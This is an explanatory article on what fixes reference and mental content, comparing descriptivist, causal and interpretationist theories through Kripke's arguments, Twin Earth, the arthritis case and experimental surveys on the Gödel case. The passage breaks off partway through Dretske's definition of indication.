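# What fixes reference and mental content: causal connection, description or best explanation

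## What reference and mental content are, and three answers to what fixes them

Reference is the relation between a word or thought and the thing it picks out. The name "Mount Kilimanjaro" refers to a mountain, which is its referent. Proper names have long been the standard example, but concepts, mental maps and pictures can also refer, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reference* (2003).

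Mental content is the counterpart of reference for states of mind. It is what a belief, wish or fear is about, for example that it is raining. A word is a sound or a row of marks, and a belief presumably has something to do with brain activity. Neither resembles a mountain or rain, so philosophers of language and mind ask what makes a word or mental state about one thing rather than another.

Much of the debate concerns propositional attitudes, which are states such as belief or desire that a person has towards a proposition. A proposition is what a sentence expresses, and it is true or false. If Anna believes that it is raining and Ben hopes that it is raining, their states share a content but differ in attitude. If Anna and Ben have the same belief, they are either both right or both wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Meaning* argues from this that content settles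 reference, so two expressions with the same content must pick out the same thing. But expressions that pick out the same thing can differ in content.

### Hearts, kidneys and intensions

The usual example comes from Quine's *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951), which compares "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney". Suppose that every animal with a heart has a kidney and vice versa. (Quine wrote only that this is "perhaps" so, and the argument doesn't depend on whether it is.) The two phrases then have the same extension, which is the class of things a general term is true of. Yet "every creature with a heart has a heart" is trivial, while somebody had to discover that every creature with a heart has a kidney.

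Belief reports strengthen the argument, since that difference in informativeness might look like a mere intuition on its own. John may believe that every creature with a heart has a heart but have no opinion about kidneys. Then "John believes that every creature with a heart has a heart" is true and "John believes that every creature with a heart has a kidney" is false, although the two reports differ only in phrases with the same extension. The phrases must therefore contribute more than their extension to the reports.

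One candidate for the extra ingredient is an intension, a notion that goes back to Rudolf Carnap. An intension is a function that gives a term's referent in each possible world, where a possible world is a complete way things might have been. Someone can understand "the tallest man in the world" without knowing who he is. Such a person knows how to tell who he would be, given everybody's height. In the example of hearts and kidneys, let H(w) be the set of creatures that have a heart in world w, and K(w) the set that have a kidney in w. The two sets are the same in the actual world, but in some other possible world v an animal has a heart but no kidney. H(v) ≠ K(v), so H and K are different functions. Sentences also have intensions, which are functions from possible worlds to truth or falsity.

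Intensions do not capture every difference in content. "2 + 2 = 4" and "there are infinitely many prime numbers" are both true in every possible world, so they have the same intension, but a child may believe the first without ever having considered the second. Some philosophers respond by adding impossible worlds, where one sentence can be true and the other false. Others conclude that propositions are more fine-grained than intensions. Quine, more sceptical than either group, thought that a theory of meaning had only to study which expressions are synonymous and which statements are true by meaning alone, and that it might well abandon meanings themselves as "obscure intermediary entities". His example is good evidence that there is more to meaning than reference, but it does not show what else there is.

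### Semantics and metasemantics

A semantic theory assigns meanings to expressions. It might say, for example, that "water" means the stuff in rivers and taps. A metasemantic theory describes the facts that give expressions their meanings, such as what it is about English speakers that makes "water" mean that stuff. David Lewis separated the two in 1970 and warned that "only confusion comes of mixing these two topics". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on meaning compares them to two tasks for an anthropologist studying table manners. She might record which acts count as rude in a community. She might also ask how any set of rules comes to be a group's etiquette, which no list of rude acts would explain.

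The same division applies to states of mind. If one of Anna's mental states is the belief that there is milk in the fridge, that is a semantic fact about the state. Metasemantics is the study of what facts about Anna, and perhaps about her surroundings, make it that belief.

Proper names show how easily people confuse semantic and metasemantic claims, and Kawczyński (2026) uses them to distinguish the two in *Biosemantics and Magnetism as Metametasemantic Theories*. The claim that "Aristotle" means the same as "the pupil of Plato who taught Alexander" is semantic. Someone else may hold that the name simply stands for the man, and that the description only determines which man that is. This is a metasemantic claim, and objections that refute the semantic one may not refute it.

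Metasemantic theories of words tend to appeal to the mind. Lewis explained the meaning of sentences by conventions that connect them with speakers' beliefs. Paul Grice explained it by speakers' intentions to produce beliefs in their hearers. Both explanations take the contents of beliefs and intentions for granted, so anyone who wants to explain representation in terms of something else still has to account for mental content. Donald Davidson concluded that a theory must explain belief and meaning together. His reason was that a speaker calls a sentence true partly because of what it means to her and partly because of what she believes, and an observer who knows neither cannot work out one without the other.

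### The thermostat puzzle

A thermostat can illustrate the metasemantic question. Many thermostats contain a spring made of two metals that expand at different rates, so it bends as the temperature changes. Suppose the spring closes a switch whenever the room falls below 20 degrees. If the switch controls a heater, the device warms a cold room and stops at 20, and people naturally say that it "wants" the room at 20 degrees. If the switch controls an air conditioner, the device chills a room that is already cold and keeps chilling it. The spring is the same in both cases, so an engineer who examined only the springs of two such thermostats in one house could not tell whether they worked together or against each other.

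Where is the thermostat's goal? If it is in the spring, both devices have the same goal, even though one holds the room at 20 degrees and the other drives it away from 20. If it is in the wiring, an electrician can change the goal without touching the inside of the device. If it is in our account of the device, we need to ask whether another observer could be equally justified in giving it a different goal or none.

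The puzzle applies to human desires even if, as one can fairly object, a thermostat has no goals and talk of what it wants is a figure of speech. It comes from an online exchange about reading human values off a brain. A brain is also connected to the world through inputs and outputs, so one can ask whether the object of a desire depends on the brain, on what lies at the far end of the nerves, or on the best explanation of the whole.

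### Three answers

One family of answers appeals to causal connection. Peter Geach, Keith Donnellan and Saul Kripke each developed a version for names around 1970. Somebody names an object, typically while perceiving it, and other speakers pick up the name from one another in a chain that leads back to that act. A speaker far down the chain need not be able to describe the bearer. Others have extended the idea to general terms and to thoughts. On this view, a thought is about water because the thinker, or her community, has had the right kind of dealings with water. Similarly, a thermostat's wiring determines its goal. A persistent difficulty is that anything has many causes. The people who first used "water" in front of a pool of H2O were also in front of a liquid, and a colourless one, so a causal theorist has to explain why the word attached to the substance and not to liquids in general.

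Descriptivists hold that reference depends on what the thinker has in mind. On the classical view, associated with Gottlob Frege and Bertrand Russell, a name refers to whatever uniquely satisfies the description its user attaches to it. Everyday talk gives this some support. If a friend says that Boris likes to party, and you know two people called Boris, you ask which one she means, and the answer "the former Prime Minister" seems to settle it. A descriptivist who takes the description to give the name's meaning can also explain how "Santa Claus" is meaningful though nobody bears the name. The description may itself mention causes, as in "the cause of this experience", which gives the view much of what causal theorists wanted. Nothing in a bending spring could serve as a description of a heater, so a descriptivist will probably deny that the spring has any goal concerning heaters. But people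 often know too little to single out the person they are talking about. A description also consists of further words or concepts, whose content needs explaining in turn.

On the remaining family of answers, a system has whatever contents figure in the best explanation of what it does. The main form is interpretationism. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) described a strategy of treating a thing as a rational agent, working out which beliefs and desires it ought to have given its situation and purpose, and predicting that it will act on them. On his view, anything whose behaviour this strategy predicts reliably and in many cases is a believer, and it believes what the most predictive interpretation assigns to it. Davidson gave a similar role to charity, the rule that an interpretation should make a speaker largely right.

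Dennett was willing to apply the strategy to a thermostat. Jonathan Bennett's *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* explains why the switch closed at noon by crediting the device with a perception that the room is colder than 65 degrees, a desire for 65 and a thought about what closing the switch would do. This adds little to the mechanical explanation, since the bending of the spring already accounts for every closing of the switch. Bennett contrasted the thermostat with an animal that seeks food in many different ways and in response to many different cues. No single chemical explanation covers all those episodes, but "it wants food" does. That gives an interpretationist a reason to take the animal's desires more seriously than the thermostat's. Two quite different interpretations might still explain the same behaviour equally well. Kawczyński regards this sort of indeterminacy as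 probably the biggest challenge for every metasemantic theory, so causal theorists and descriptivists face it too.

### Three questions that people run together

These views answer different questions, so it is misleading to place them on a single line, with causal theorists at the "outside" end, descriptivists at the "inside" end and interpretationists off to the side.

Externalists hold that mental content depends at least in part on the thinker's environment. Internalists hold that it depends only on the thinker's body, in particular the brain, and call such content narrow. The best-known argument for externalism is Hilary Putnam's Twin Earth, a story about exact duplicates who live among different liquids. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalism and Externalism in the Philosophy of Mind and Language* sets out another, from Tyler Burge. A patient believes, wrongly, that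 he has arthritis in his thigh. A physical duplicate of his grew up in a community where "arthritis" also covers a disease of the muscles. Burge held that the two men have different beliefs. Critics reply that both have the same slightly odd concept. Whoever is right, the men differ in how the people around them use a word, not in their own contact with the disease, so an externalist need not hold a simple causal theory.

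Does a term reach its referent through a causal link or because the referent fits a description? This question is about the mechanism of reference, so a descriptivist can answer "by description" and still agree with an externalist that the referent depends on the world. Two people with identical brains, living in worlds where different men are tallest, may both have the description "the tallest man in the world" in mind and refer to different men. The descriptivist expects this, because the description picks somebody out only together with the facts about height. On this view, the two thinkers share the intension. An externalist can still object that the words inside the description, such as "man", owe their own content to the environment, and the two sides do disagree about that.

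Would a system's states have the same content if nobody interpreted it? Dennett refused to choose between two opposed views of belief. On one, whether a person has a given belief is an internal matter of fact, like whether she has a virus, and observers can only make good guesses about it. On the other, it is more like whether she has style, and the answer depends on what one is interested in. He argued that people are free to adopt or ignore his predictive strategy, but that how well it would work on a given system is an objective fact. On this view, belief is perfectly real, though only someone who adopts the strategy can discern it.

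An interpretationist of this sort can also be an externalist. Dennett observed that a thermostat's control mechanism, with other attachments, could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. He argued that the thermostat's belief, such as it is, concerns a particular boiler because that is the boiler it is connected to. The interpreter assigns the belief, but which boiler it is about depends on the wiring. If an electrician connects the thermostat to an air conditioner instead, the most predictive interpretation of it changes, even though its spring is unchanged.

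## Reference through description, and the case against it

For much of the twentieth century, most philosophers who wrote about names assumed that a name refers to its bearer through something the speaker believes about the bearer. Frege and Russell had adopted such views because these views solve puzzles that arise if a name only stands for an object.

### The puzzles that descriptions solve

Frege's puzzle is about identity statements. "Hesperus" is an old name for the evening star and "Phosphorus" for the morning star, and both are the planet Venus. If each name contributed only its bearer to a sentence, "Hesperus is Phosphorus" would be as trivial as "Hesperus is Hesperus", but people had to discover it by watching the sky. In 1892 Frege concluded that a name also has a sense, a way of presenting its bearer. Scholars disagree about whether he took senses to be descriptions. If senses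 are descriptions, the puzzle is easy to solve, because it is informative to learn that the bright body in the western sky after sunset is also the bright body in the eastern sky before dawn.

Russell was concerned with expressions that stand for nothing. "The king of France is bald" is meaningful although France has no king. He analysed the sentence as the claim that exactly one thing is king of France and that this thing is bald. With K for "is king of France" and B for "is bald":

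∃x (K(x) ∧ ∀y (K(y) → y = x) ∧ B(x))

The sentence makes sense but is false, since nothing is K. Russell took ordinary names to be abbreviated descriptions, so the analysis applies to them too. Suppose "Odysseus" is short for "the king of Ithaca who thought of the wooden horse". Then "Odysseus never existed" means that no single person fits the description, which may well be true.

Descriptions also explain how people can think about a particular object they have never encountered. Russell held that only Bismarck could think of Bismarck directly, and that the rest of us think of him through a description, such as "the first Chancellor of the German Empire", which picks him out because only he fits it.

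An obvious difficulty is that speakers know different things about the person named. If "Aristotle" is short for "the teacher of Alexander" when Anna uses it and "the author of the *Nicomachean Ethics*" when Ben does, they mean different things by the name. And if somebody else had taught Alexander, Anna would have been talking about that other man. John Searle proposed in 1958 that a name goes with a loose cluster of descriptions, and that its bearer has to satisfy enough of them but not all. Kripke later compared this to a vote. Each property that the speaker believes Aristotle to have gets a weight, and the name refers to the one object that has most of them by weight. If no single object does, the name does not refer. If the properties are being born in Stagira, studying with Plato, teaching Alexander and writing the *Nicomachean Ethics*, all with equal weight, the name still refers to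 Aristotle even if he never taught Alexander, because he has the other three.

Kripke required that any such theory not be circular. The properties in the vote cannot include "being the man to whom I refer as Aristotle", because the vote is supposed to determine who that is.

### Giving the meaning and fixing the referent

A description can give the meaning of a name or only fix its referent. Victorian Londoners began to use "Jack the Ripper" for whoever had murdered certain women. If "the man who murdered these women" gives the meaning of the name, the two expressions are interchangeable. If it only fixes the referent, Londoners used the description to settle which man they would talk about, and from then on the name simply stands for him.

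The difference between giving a name's meaning and only fixing its referent appears when people talk about what might have happened. The police might have jailed the man for some other crime before he killed anybody. Jack the Ripper would then not have been a murderer, and the description would have applied to somebody else or to nobody. This is much easier to understand if the description only fixed the name's referent. Kripke agreed that descriptions sometimes do this, but in *Naming and Necessity*, three lectures he gave at Princeton in 1970, he argued that names such as "Aristotle" and "Gödel" do not normally work this way, and that names are not synonymous with descriptions.

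### The modal argument

Suppose that "Aristotle" means "the teacher of Alexander". Kripke's modal argument, which is about possibility and necessity, can take this form:

1. If two expressions have the same meaning, exchanging one for the other cannot turn a necessary truth into a sentence that is false in some possible world.
2. "If exactly one person taught Alexander, the teacher of Alexander taught him" is true in every possible world.
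3. "If exactly one person taught Alexander, Aristotle taught him" is false in some possible worlds, since Aristotle might have died at the age of two and another man might have got the post.
4. So "Aristotle" does not mean "the teacher of Alexander".

Kripke's explanation is that a name is a rigid designator, meaning that it refers to the same individual in every possible world where that individual exists. "Richard Nixon" is rigid, but "the winner of the 1968 United States presidential election" is not, since Hubert Humphrey won in some worlds. The name's intension is a constant function, while the description's has different values in different worlds.

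The argument also applies to clusters of descriptions, because Aristotle would have lacked nearly every property in the cluster if he had died at two. But it doesn't rule out descriptions that only fix a name's referent, as in the case of "Jack the Ripper". A descriptivist can therefore accept every premise and still hold that descriptions determine what a name refers to, though not what it means.

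Those who want descriptions to give the meanings of names, as well as fix their reference, can make the descriptions rigid. "The actual teacher of Alexander" refers in every possible world to the man who taught Alexander in ours. Scott Soames objected that this account gets beliefs wrong, because people in another possible world could believe that Aristotle was a philosopher without having any beliefs about our world, yet the rigid description is about our world.

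A different response is to give each term two intensions. The primary intension specifies what the term refers to if a given world turns out to be the actual one. The secondary intension specifies what it refers to in worlds we consider as mere alternatives to ours. The modal argument is about secondary intensions, but in *A Defense of Russellian Descriptivism*, van der Gaast (2014) sets out to defend a notion of meaning as primary intension. He deliberately says little about rigid designation because he wants to leave open an explanation of necessity in terms of meaning. That explanation would be circular if meaning already depended on necessity.

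### The epistemic argument

Kripke's epistemic argument is about what speakers can know in advance of any investigation, or a priori.

1. If Anna's name "Aristotle" refers to whoever taught Alexander, and she understands the name, she can know a priori that Aristotle taught Alexander if he existed.
2. She cannot know this a priori, because an archive might contain proof that Aristotle's admirers made the story up.
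3. So her name does not refer to whoever taught Alexander.

This argument applies to reference-fixing descriptions too, but only for names like "Aristotle". The Londoners who introduced "Jack the Ripper" knew, without investigating further, that if one man had committed the murders, Jack the Ripper was that man. A cluster theorist can add that we know a priori only that Aristotle had most of the properties we attribute to him, not that he had any particular one. Kripke denied that we know even this a priori, and it does seem possible to discover that most of what we believe about some ancient figure is legend.

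The descriptivist can also look for a description that no historical evidence could show to be false of Aristotle. "The bearer of the name 'Aristotle'" is a good candidate. Jerrold Katz defended a view of this sort, but he did not claim that the description determines who the bearer is. It could hardly do so, since a theory of reference should explain what makes someone the bearer of a name. Kripke also found it suspicious that such a theory should apply to names and not to other words.

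### Ignorance and error

The argument from ignorance and error is the most damaging objection because it applies to descriptions that give a name's meaning, descriptions that fix its reference, and clusters of descriptions. It concerns only whom a speaker actually refers to.

Many people know only one thing about Richard Feynman, that he was a physicist. That description fits thousands of people equally well, so the theory implies that these speakers refer to no one when they say "Feynman". But if one of these speakers asks "When did Feynman die?", the question is surely about Feynman. If so, a speaker can refer to someone without having a description that fits only that person.

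Kripke used the example of Kurt Gödel to argue that such a description is not enough either. Many people have heard only that Gödel proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. Suppose that a man called Schmidt did the work, and that Gödel got hold of the manuscript and received the credit. The description "the man who proved the incompleteness of arithmetic" would then be true only of Schmidt. If the description determines reference, ordinary speakers who say "Gödel" have been talking about Schmidt all along. Kripke answered, "But it seems we are not. We simply are not." The descriptivist must reject this verdict or find another description.

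In Kripke's Jonah case, the description fits nobody. Suppose no prophet was ever inside a big fish, but the story grew up around a real man. We would naturally say that Jonah existed but did none of the things people tell of him, whereas on the classical theory the name has no referent.

Kripke's own account replaces the description with a chain of speakers that leads back to the original naming. Many descriptivists have replied that speakers can defer to one another. If Anna's description is "the man whom my teachers call 'Gödel'", it picks out Gödel and not Schmidt, even if she knows no mathematics. But her teachers need some way of referring to Gödel themselves. If they defer to a textbook and its author defers to them, none of them refers to anyone. Anna may also misremember where she learnt the name, in which case her description may not pick out Gödel.

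Ding and Liu (2022) proposed that the reference of "Gödel" could be fixed by a description of a social fact, roughly "the man who gets the credit for the incompleteness proof", and argued that this is not circular. D'Agruma (2024), in *Social facts, circularity and causal-historical connections in experimental semantics*, replies that such a description is either circular or presupposes the causal chain. Gödel's colleagues could credit him by pointing at him, but nearly everyone who credits him today does so by name, so the worry about circularity is serious for them.

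Frank Jackson's reply is more general. If people agree about whom "Gödel" refers to in one imaginary case after another, they must be relying on something, and whatever that is can serve as the description. Jackson concluded that no verdict about cases could refute descriptivism, but this also makes the view hard to test. A theorist may be able to state the condition that a name's bearer meets even if no speaker has it in mind, just as a linguist can state rules of grammar that few speakers could formulate. Devitt and Sterelny, whom van der Gaast quotes alongside Jackson, thought description theories "wrong not merely in details but in fundamentals".

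### Elms and beeches

Hilary Putnam extended the argument from ignorance to general terms in 1975. He said he could not tell an elm from a beech, and his idea of each was just of a big tree that loses its leaves in autumn. Yet his word "elm" referred to elms and his word "beech" to beeches, so his ideas cannot have determined which tree each word referred to. Putnam explained this by a division of linguistic labour, in which some members of a community can identify elms and the rest rely on them.

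The deferential reply is most natural here: Putnam did associate different descriptions with the two words, namely "the tree that experts call 'elm'" and "the tree that experts call 'beech'". This explains how a layman refers, but the experts cannot all refer by deferring. The reply also makes an English word part of what Putnam thinks. A German who knows equally little about trees would defer to what experts call "Ulme", so the two could not share the belief that elms lose their leaves.

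### Do people share the judgement about Gödel?

The argument from error depends on a judgement about whom speakers refer to in the story. Kripke thought such judgements "very heavy evidence", but for three decades hardly anyone checked whether people outside philosophy shared his. Machery, Mallon and colleagues (2004), in *Semantics, cross-cultural style*, compared undergraduates at Rutgers University and the University of Hong Kong. They predicted that the Hong Kong students would give more descriptivist answers, because earlier psychological work had suggested that East Asians rely more on similarity when they classify things and Westerners more on causes.

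After exclusions, 31 Western and 41 Chinese students remained. Each read four stories in English, two modeled on Kripke's Gödel case and two on his Jonah case. In one, all John has heard about Gödel is that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, but Schmidt actually proved it. The students had to choose whether John, when he uses the name "Gödel", is talking about the person who really discovered the proof or the person who got hold of the manuscript and claimed credit. Another story replaced Gödel with the Chinese astronomer Tsu Ch'ung Chih. An answer in line with Kripke's view scored one point, so each student scored from 0 to 2 on each pair of stories.

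On the Gödel stories the Western mean was 1.13 and the Chinese mean 0.63, a statistically significant difference. On the Jonah stories the means were 1.23 and 1.32, which did not differ significantly. Machery and colleagues suggested that the Jonah stories might have been too long, or that both groups were reluctant to say that a speaker was talking about nobody. The standard deviations on the Gödel stories were above 0.8 on a scale of two points, so people within each group disagreed a great deal. The Western mean on these stories was also only a little above what coin-tossing would produce.

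Attempts to replicate the finding have had mixed results. FORRT's *Semantics, cross-cultural style*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists an attempt by Cova and colleagues (2018) as a failure and one by Islam and Baggio (2020) as mixed. Islam and Baggio found the cultural difference again, between Norway and Bangladesh. But the participants who did not side with Kripke did not give the answers that a description theory predicts either, so an answer against Kripke does not necessarily support Russell.

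van Dongen, Colombo and colleagues (2021) pooled 13 studies with 4,691 participants. On Gödel stories in the original format, 55% of Western answers and 36% of East Asian answers agreed with Kripke. Where studies tested both groups, Westerners were 1.36 times as likely to give such an answer, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.20 to 1.54. On the other stories, nearly all of the Jonah type, there was no cultural difference. Results varied so much from study to study that van Dongen and colleagues expected the ratio in a new study to lie anywhere between 1.03 and 1.80, which may be why some replications fail. There does seem to be an average difference, but it is modest and largely confined to one kind of story.

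The cause of the cultural difference is less clear. Li, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *What is in a name?*, found it in seven-year-olds in the United States and China, so later education cannot explain it. Sytsma and Livengood pointed out in 2011 that the question about John is ambiguous. People can answer from the point of view of John, who thinks he is talking about the discoverer, or of the narrator, who knows about the theft. When experimenters explicitly ask for the narrator's view, both groups give more Kripkean answers. Li (2023), in *The origin of cross-cultural differences in referential intuitions*, attributes the difference largely to habits of taking another person's perspective. If that is right, the two groups may not disagree about reference.

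### What survey answers can show about reference

A more basic doubt is whether the stories measure views about reference. In *Semantics, Cross-Category Style*, Toorman and Haukioja replaced the names in the stories with invented words for tools and games. In one, students learn that a "magnometer" measures magnetic fields, but the instruments actually measure the spectrum of light. Whether something is a tool of a given kind presumably depends on its function, not on a chain of speakers, so people should not give "causal" answers. In the second experiment, each of 1,043 British participants answered one question about one story. The table gives the percentage of answers that experimenters would count as causal. The last four rows cover two stories. Each had two versions of a true-or-false question, one where "true" was the descriptivist answer and one where it was the causal answer.

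| Story and question | Proper name | Tool word | Game word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel | 74 | 49 | 31 |
| Dog race | 75 | 61 | 71 |
| Ambiorix, "true" is descriptivist | 71 | 82 | 76 |
| Ambiorix, "true" is causal | 86 | 96 | 79 |
| Tsu Ch'ung Chih, "true" is descriptivist | 95 | 67 | 61 |
| Tsu Ch'ung Chih, "true" is causal | 84 | 69 | 83 |

Toorman and Haukioja suspect that participants may be repeating what the narrator has told them. Participants may also pick up a new description from the story, such as "the man who stole the proof", in which case a descriptivist would predict the "causal" answer too. One could respond that speakers borrow tool words from one another much as they borrow names, but then the stories would not show anything special about names. The Gödel question still has some value, because in the original wording participants gave significantly more causal answers for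 names than for either tool or game words, so something about names made a difference there.

Even if a survey does measure what people think about reference, their opinions can differ from how they use names. For this reason, Devitt and Porot (2018), in *The Reference of Proper Names*, had participants write their own sentences, and reported that their use of names was decisive evidence against classical description theories. The tool and game experiment copied only the true-or-false questions from that study, not the writing task, so it does not directly undermine this result.

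Devitt argued in 2011 that philosophers' judgements deserve more trust than students'. Machery and colleagues had already rejected that idea in 2004, partly because philosophical training may merely reinforce a shared opinion. Slezak, in *Philosophers, Autistics & Three Year-Olds*, thinks the dispute misses a deeper problem, because even a judgement that everyone shared could be an illusion, like the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which lines of the same length look unequal. The comparison is only partly apt. The length of the lines, which we can check with a ruler, doesn't depend on what anyone thinks, but what "Gödel" refers to presumably depends on how people use the name. People could all have a false theory of their usage, but it is harder to see how they could all be using the name wrongly.

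Different communities might use names differently, so that each set of answers was correct for the people who gave it. In *Against Arguments from Reference*, Mallon, Machery and colleagues conclude that philosophers should stop deriving substantial conclusions from theories of reference. But the surveys bear on only part of the case against descriptivism. Stanley (2008), in *What Kripke Should have Said*, pointed out that the Gödel story is one of many arguments. No answer to it affects the modal argument or explains how people who know only that Feynman was a physicist can talk about him.

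There are also real cases of error. Many people's only belief about Giuseppe Peano is that he invented the standard axioms of arithmetic, but Richard Dedekind had them first. If someone with only that belief says "Peano invented the axioms", the classical theory implies that she is talking about Dedekind and that what she says is true. Yet she will most likely take it back when she learns the history.

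## Reference and content through causal connection

A speaker who wrongly credits Peano with Dedekind's axioms still seems to be talking about Peano. If her beliefs about him don't explain this, the way she learned his name might.

### Baptisms and chains

Kripke, in *Naming and Necessity*, held that a chain of speakers connects her with the original naming, even if she has forgotten who mentioned the name to her. Roughly, the account has two parts:

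1. *Baptism.* Somebody gives an object a name, either by pointing to it or by describing it. Urbain Le Verrier may have introduced "Neptune" by description, as a name for whatever planet was disturbing the orbits of certain others, before he could see it through a telescope.
2. *Transmission.* Anyone who learns the name must intend to use it with the same reference as the person from whom she heard it.

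Without the condition on intentions, the account would assign the wrong referent in easy cases. If Kripke hears of Napoleon and decides to name his pet aardvark "Napoleon", his use of the name traces back causally to the emperor, but he is talking about the aardvark. Similarly, "Santa Claus" may go back to a real saint, yet children who use the name probably don't refer to him. Kripke suggested that at some point speakers had failed to keep the reference fixed.

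The speaker need not know what the chain is. Suppose Anna heard the name "Cicero" from Smith, who was talking about the Roman orator, but later wrongly comes to believe she got it from Jones, who uses it for a German spy. If her reference depended on the description "the man Jones calls 'Cicero'", she would be talking about the spy. On Kripke's view she is talking about the orator, because only the actual chain determines whom she refers to.

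Kripke offered this as "a better picture" and not as a theory, partly because he doubted that his conditions were sufficient. In his example, a teacher tells his class that George Smith was the first to square the circle. The teacher has made this up, using the first name that occurred to him, which happens to be his neighbour's. Kripke was not sure whether the pupils now have a false belief about the neighbour, although a causal chain leads from them to that man.

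Gareth Evans raised a harder case in 1973, in which everyone has the intention Kripke requires. "Madagascar" was originally a name for part of the African mainland. Marco Polo misunderstood and applied it to the island, while intending to use it as the local people did. By Kripke's conditions, we should still be talking about the mainland. Michael Devitt replied that a baptism is only one of many occasions that tie a name to an object. Sailors who stood on the island and called it "Madagascar" repeatedly tied the name to the island, until those ties outweighed the original one. This plausibly explains how the reference changed, but it suggests that for a while there may have been no fact about which place the name stood for.

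The chain also presupposes mental content, because an intention to use a name with the same reference is itself a mental state with content. Kripke acknowledged that his outline "hardly eliminates the notion of reference". He explained how one speaker's reference depends on another's, but to explain what connects any thought to the world in the first place, a causal theorist has to apply the idea of causal connection to mental states.

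### Twin Earth

The step from words to thoughts began with a story about a word. Putnam (1975), in *The meaning of 'meaning'*, imagined a planet just like Earth, except that the liquid in its rivers and taps is not H2O. It has a long chemical formula that he abbreviated as XYZ, and at normal temperatures and pressures it is indistinguishable from water. In 1750, when neither planet has the chemistry to tell the liquids apart, a man called Oscar lives on Earth and his exact duplicate lives on Twin Earth. The argument runs:

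1. Oscar and his twin are in the same psychological state, if such a state presupposes nothing outside the thinker.
2. Oscar's word "water" applies to H2O and not to XYZ, while his twin's applies to XYZ and not to H2O.
3. If a speaker's psychological state alone determined what his words apply to, the two men's words would apply to the same stuff.
4. So a speaker's psychological state alone does not determine what his words apply to.

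Critics mostly deny the premise about what the word applied to in 1750. Eddy Zemach objected that before modern chemistry, people could not have singled out H2O by pointing at the liquid around them, and that Putnam merely stipulated that they did. Peter Unger suggested that XYZ might be another kind of water. Putnam's defence was that a person who points to a glass and says "this liquid is called water" means to include whatever is the same liquid as most of the stuff that speakers call "water". On his view, scientists have to discover what makes two samples the same liquid, so if Oscar had called some XYZ "water", he would have made a mistake that chemists could later correct. This account is coherent, but it assumes that speakers in 1750 cared more about a liquid's hidden structure than about how it behaves, which a critic like Zemach can doubt.

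Putnam had another version that avoids Zemach's objection. In it, only an expert can tell aluminium pots from molybdenum ones, and on Twin Earth the two metals have swapped both their kitchen uses and their names. A layman on each planet may be in the same state when he says "aluminium", yet the one on Earth refers to aluminium and the one on Twin Earth to molybdenum. Metallurgists on both planets can already tell the metals apart, so we need not assume that the speakers are interested in undiscovered chemistry. The example also avoids an awkward detail of the original story, that a man whose body is more than half water cannot have an exact duplicate on a planet without any. But it makes the layman's reference depend on the experts around him as well as on the metal.

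Colin McGinn and Tyler Burge soon applied the argument to thoughts. When Oscar sincerely says "water quenches thirst", he expresses a belief that is true if and only if H2O quenches thirst, while his twin's belief is true if and only if XYZ does. Beliefs that are true under different conditions have different contents, so the two men believe different things even though their bodies are the same.

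### The arthritis case

Burge (1979), in *Individualism and the mental*, needed no unknown chemistry and no other planet for his case of the man who thinks he has arthritis in his thigh. The man also has many ordinary beliefs about arthritis, for example that it hurts more in his wrists than in his ankles. His doctor tells him that he cannot have it in his thigh, since arthritis is an inflammation of the joints. Step by step, the argument runs:

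1. The patient believes that he has arthritis in his thigh.
2. He could have had exactly the same bodily history in a community where "arthritis" also covers ailments outside the joints.
3. In that community he would have had no beliefs about arthritis, because his word "arthritis" would not have meant arthritis and he would have had no other word for it.
4. So what he believes depends partly on his community.

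Kent Bach, Tim Crane and Gabriel Segal reject the premise that the patient believes he has arthritis in his thigh. They think he has a broader notion, which philosophers call "tharthritis", and that he would have had the same notion in the other community because his inferences and behaviour would have been the same. Nicholas Georgalis agrees that the patient believes the same thing in both communities, but he thinks the belief is about arthritis, so he instead denies that the patient would lack that belief in the other community.

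The patient's behaviour supports Burge. He accepts the correction and asks what might be wrong with his thigh, like someone who has learnt that he was mistaken about a disease. Crane can reply that the man has only learnt that he was using the wrong word. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Burge himself conceded that someone who half understands a notion also has some other content that roughly captures his understanding. Critics ask why we should then credit the patient with a belief about arthritis too. The best reason is that everyone, including his doctor and his family, would say he thinks he has arthritis in his thigh.

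Reports of belief may not be a good guide to the contents that explain behaviour. Brian Loar defended this view, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism About Mental Content* gives an example in support of it. Jane, who believes that arthritis can occur in the thigh, learns that the French "arthrite" applies only to joints. She does not realise that the two words stand for one disease, and she believes that she has "arthrite" in her knee and "arthritis" in her thigh. Each belief makes the report "Jane believes that she has arthritis" true. Yet if a French doctor cured her "arthrite", she would still look for a cure for her thigh. On this view, the psychological content of beliefs need not be sensitive to the environment, even though the words we use to report them are.

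Jerry Fodor proposed a compromise in 1987. He allowed that Oscar and his twin have beliefs with different wide contents, but held that they share a narrow content, which is a function from contexts to wide contents. For the concept both men express with "water", the function gives H2O on Earth and XYZ on Twin Earth. This lets a psychologist treat the two men alike, but it also means that the narrow content is about a liquid only relative to a context.

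In a 2009 poll by the index PhilPapers, 51.1% of analytic philosophers accepted or leaned towards externalism about mental content, 20% chose internalism and 29% gave some other answer. If opinion has not moved much since, the philosopher Sarah Sawyer overstated the agreement when she told the New Statesman (2025) that "We're all externalists now".

### Information and the problem of error

Neither Twin Earth nor the arthritis case shows which relations to the world give a thought its content. Theories that try to identify these relations usually start from the sense of "means" in which smoke means fire and a tree's rings mean years of growth. In this sense, an effect can carry information about its cause even if no one interprets it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* explains that these theories aim to show how a purely physical system could have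 contents of its own. They therefore can't appeal to anyone's intentions or to what anything already means.

Suppose a thinker's brain contains a symbol, HORSE, that means horse. The symbol is perhaps a pattern of firing neurons. The simplest causal theory is that HORSE means horse because horses cause it. But cows on dark nights also cause it, so the theory implies that HORSE means "horse or cow on a dark night" and that someone who takes a cow for a horse has made no mistake. Fodor called this the disjunction problem. A theory of belief must allow for error, because beliefs are often false.

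Fred Dretske, whose *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* appeared in 1981, made the idea of carrying news precise. In a later form of his definition, a state of type R indicates a condition C if and only if C obtains and

P(C | R) = 1,

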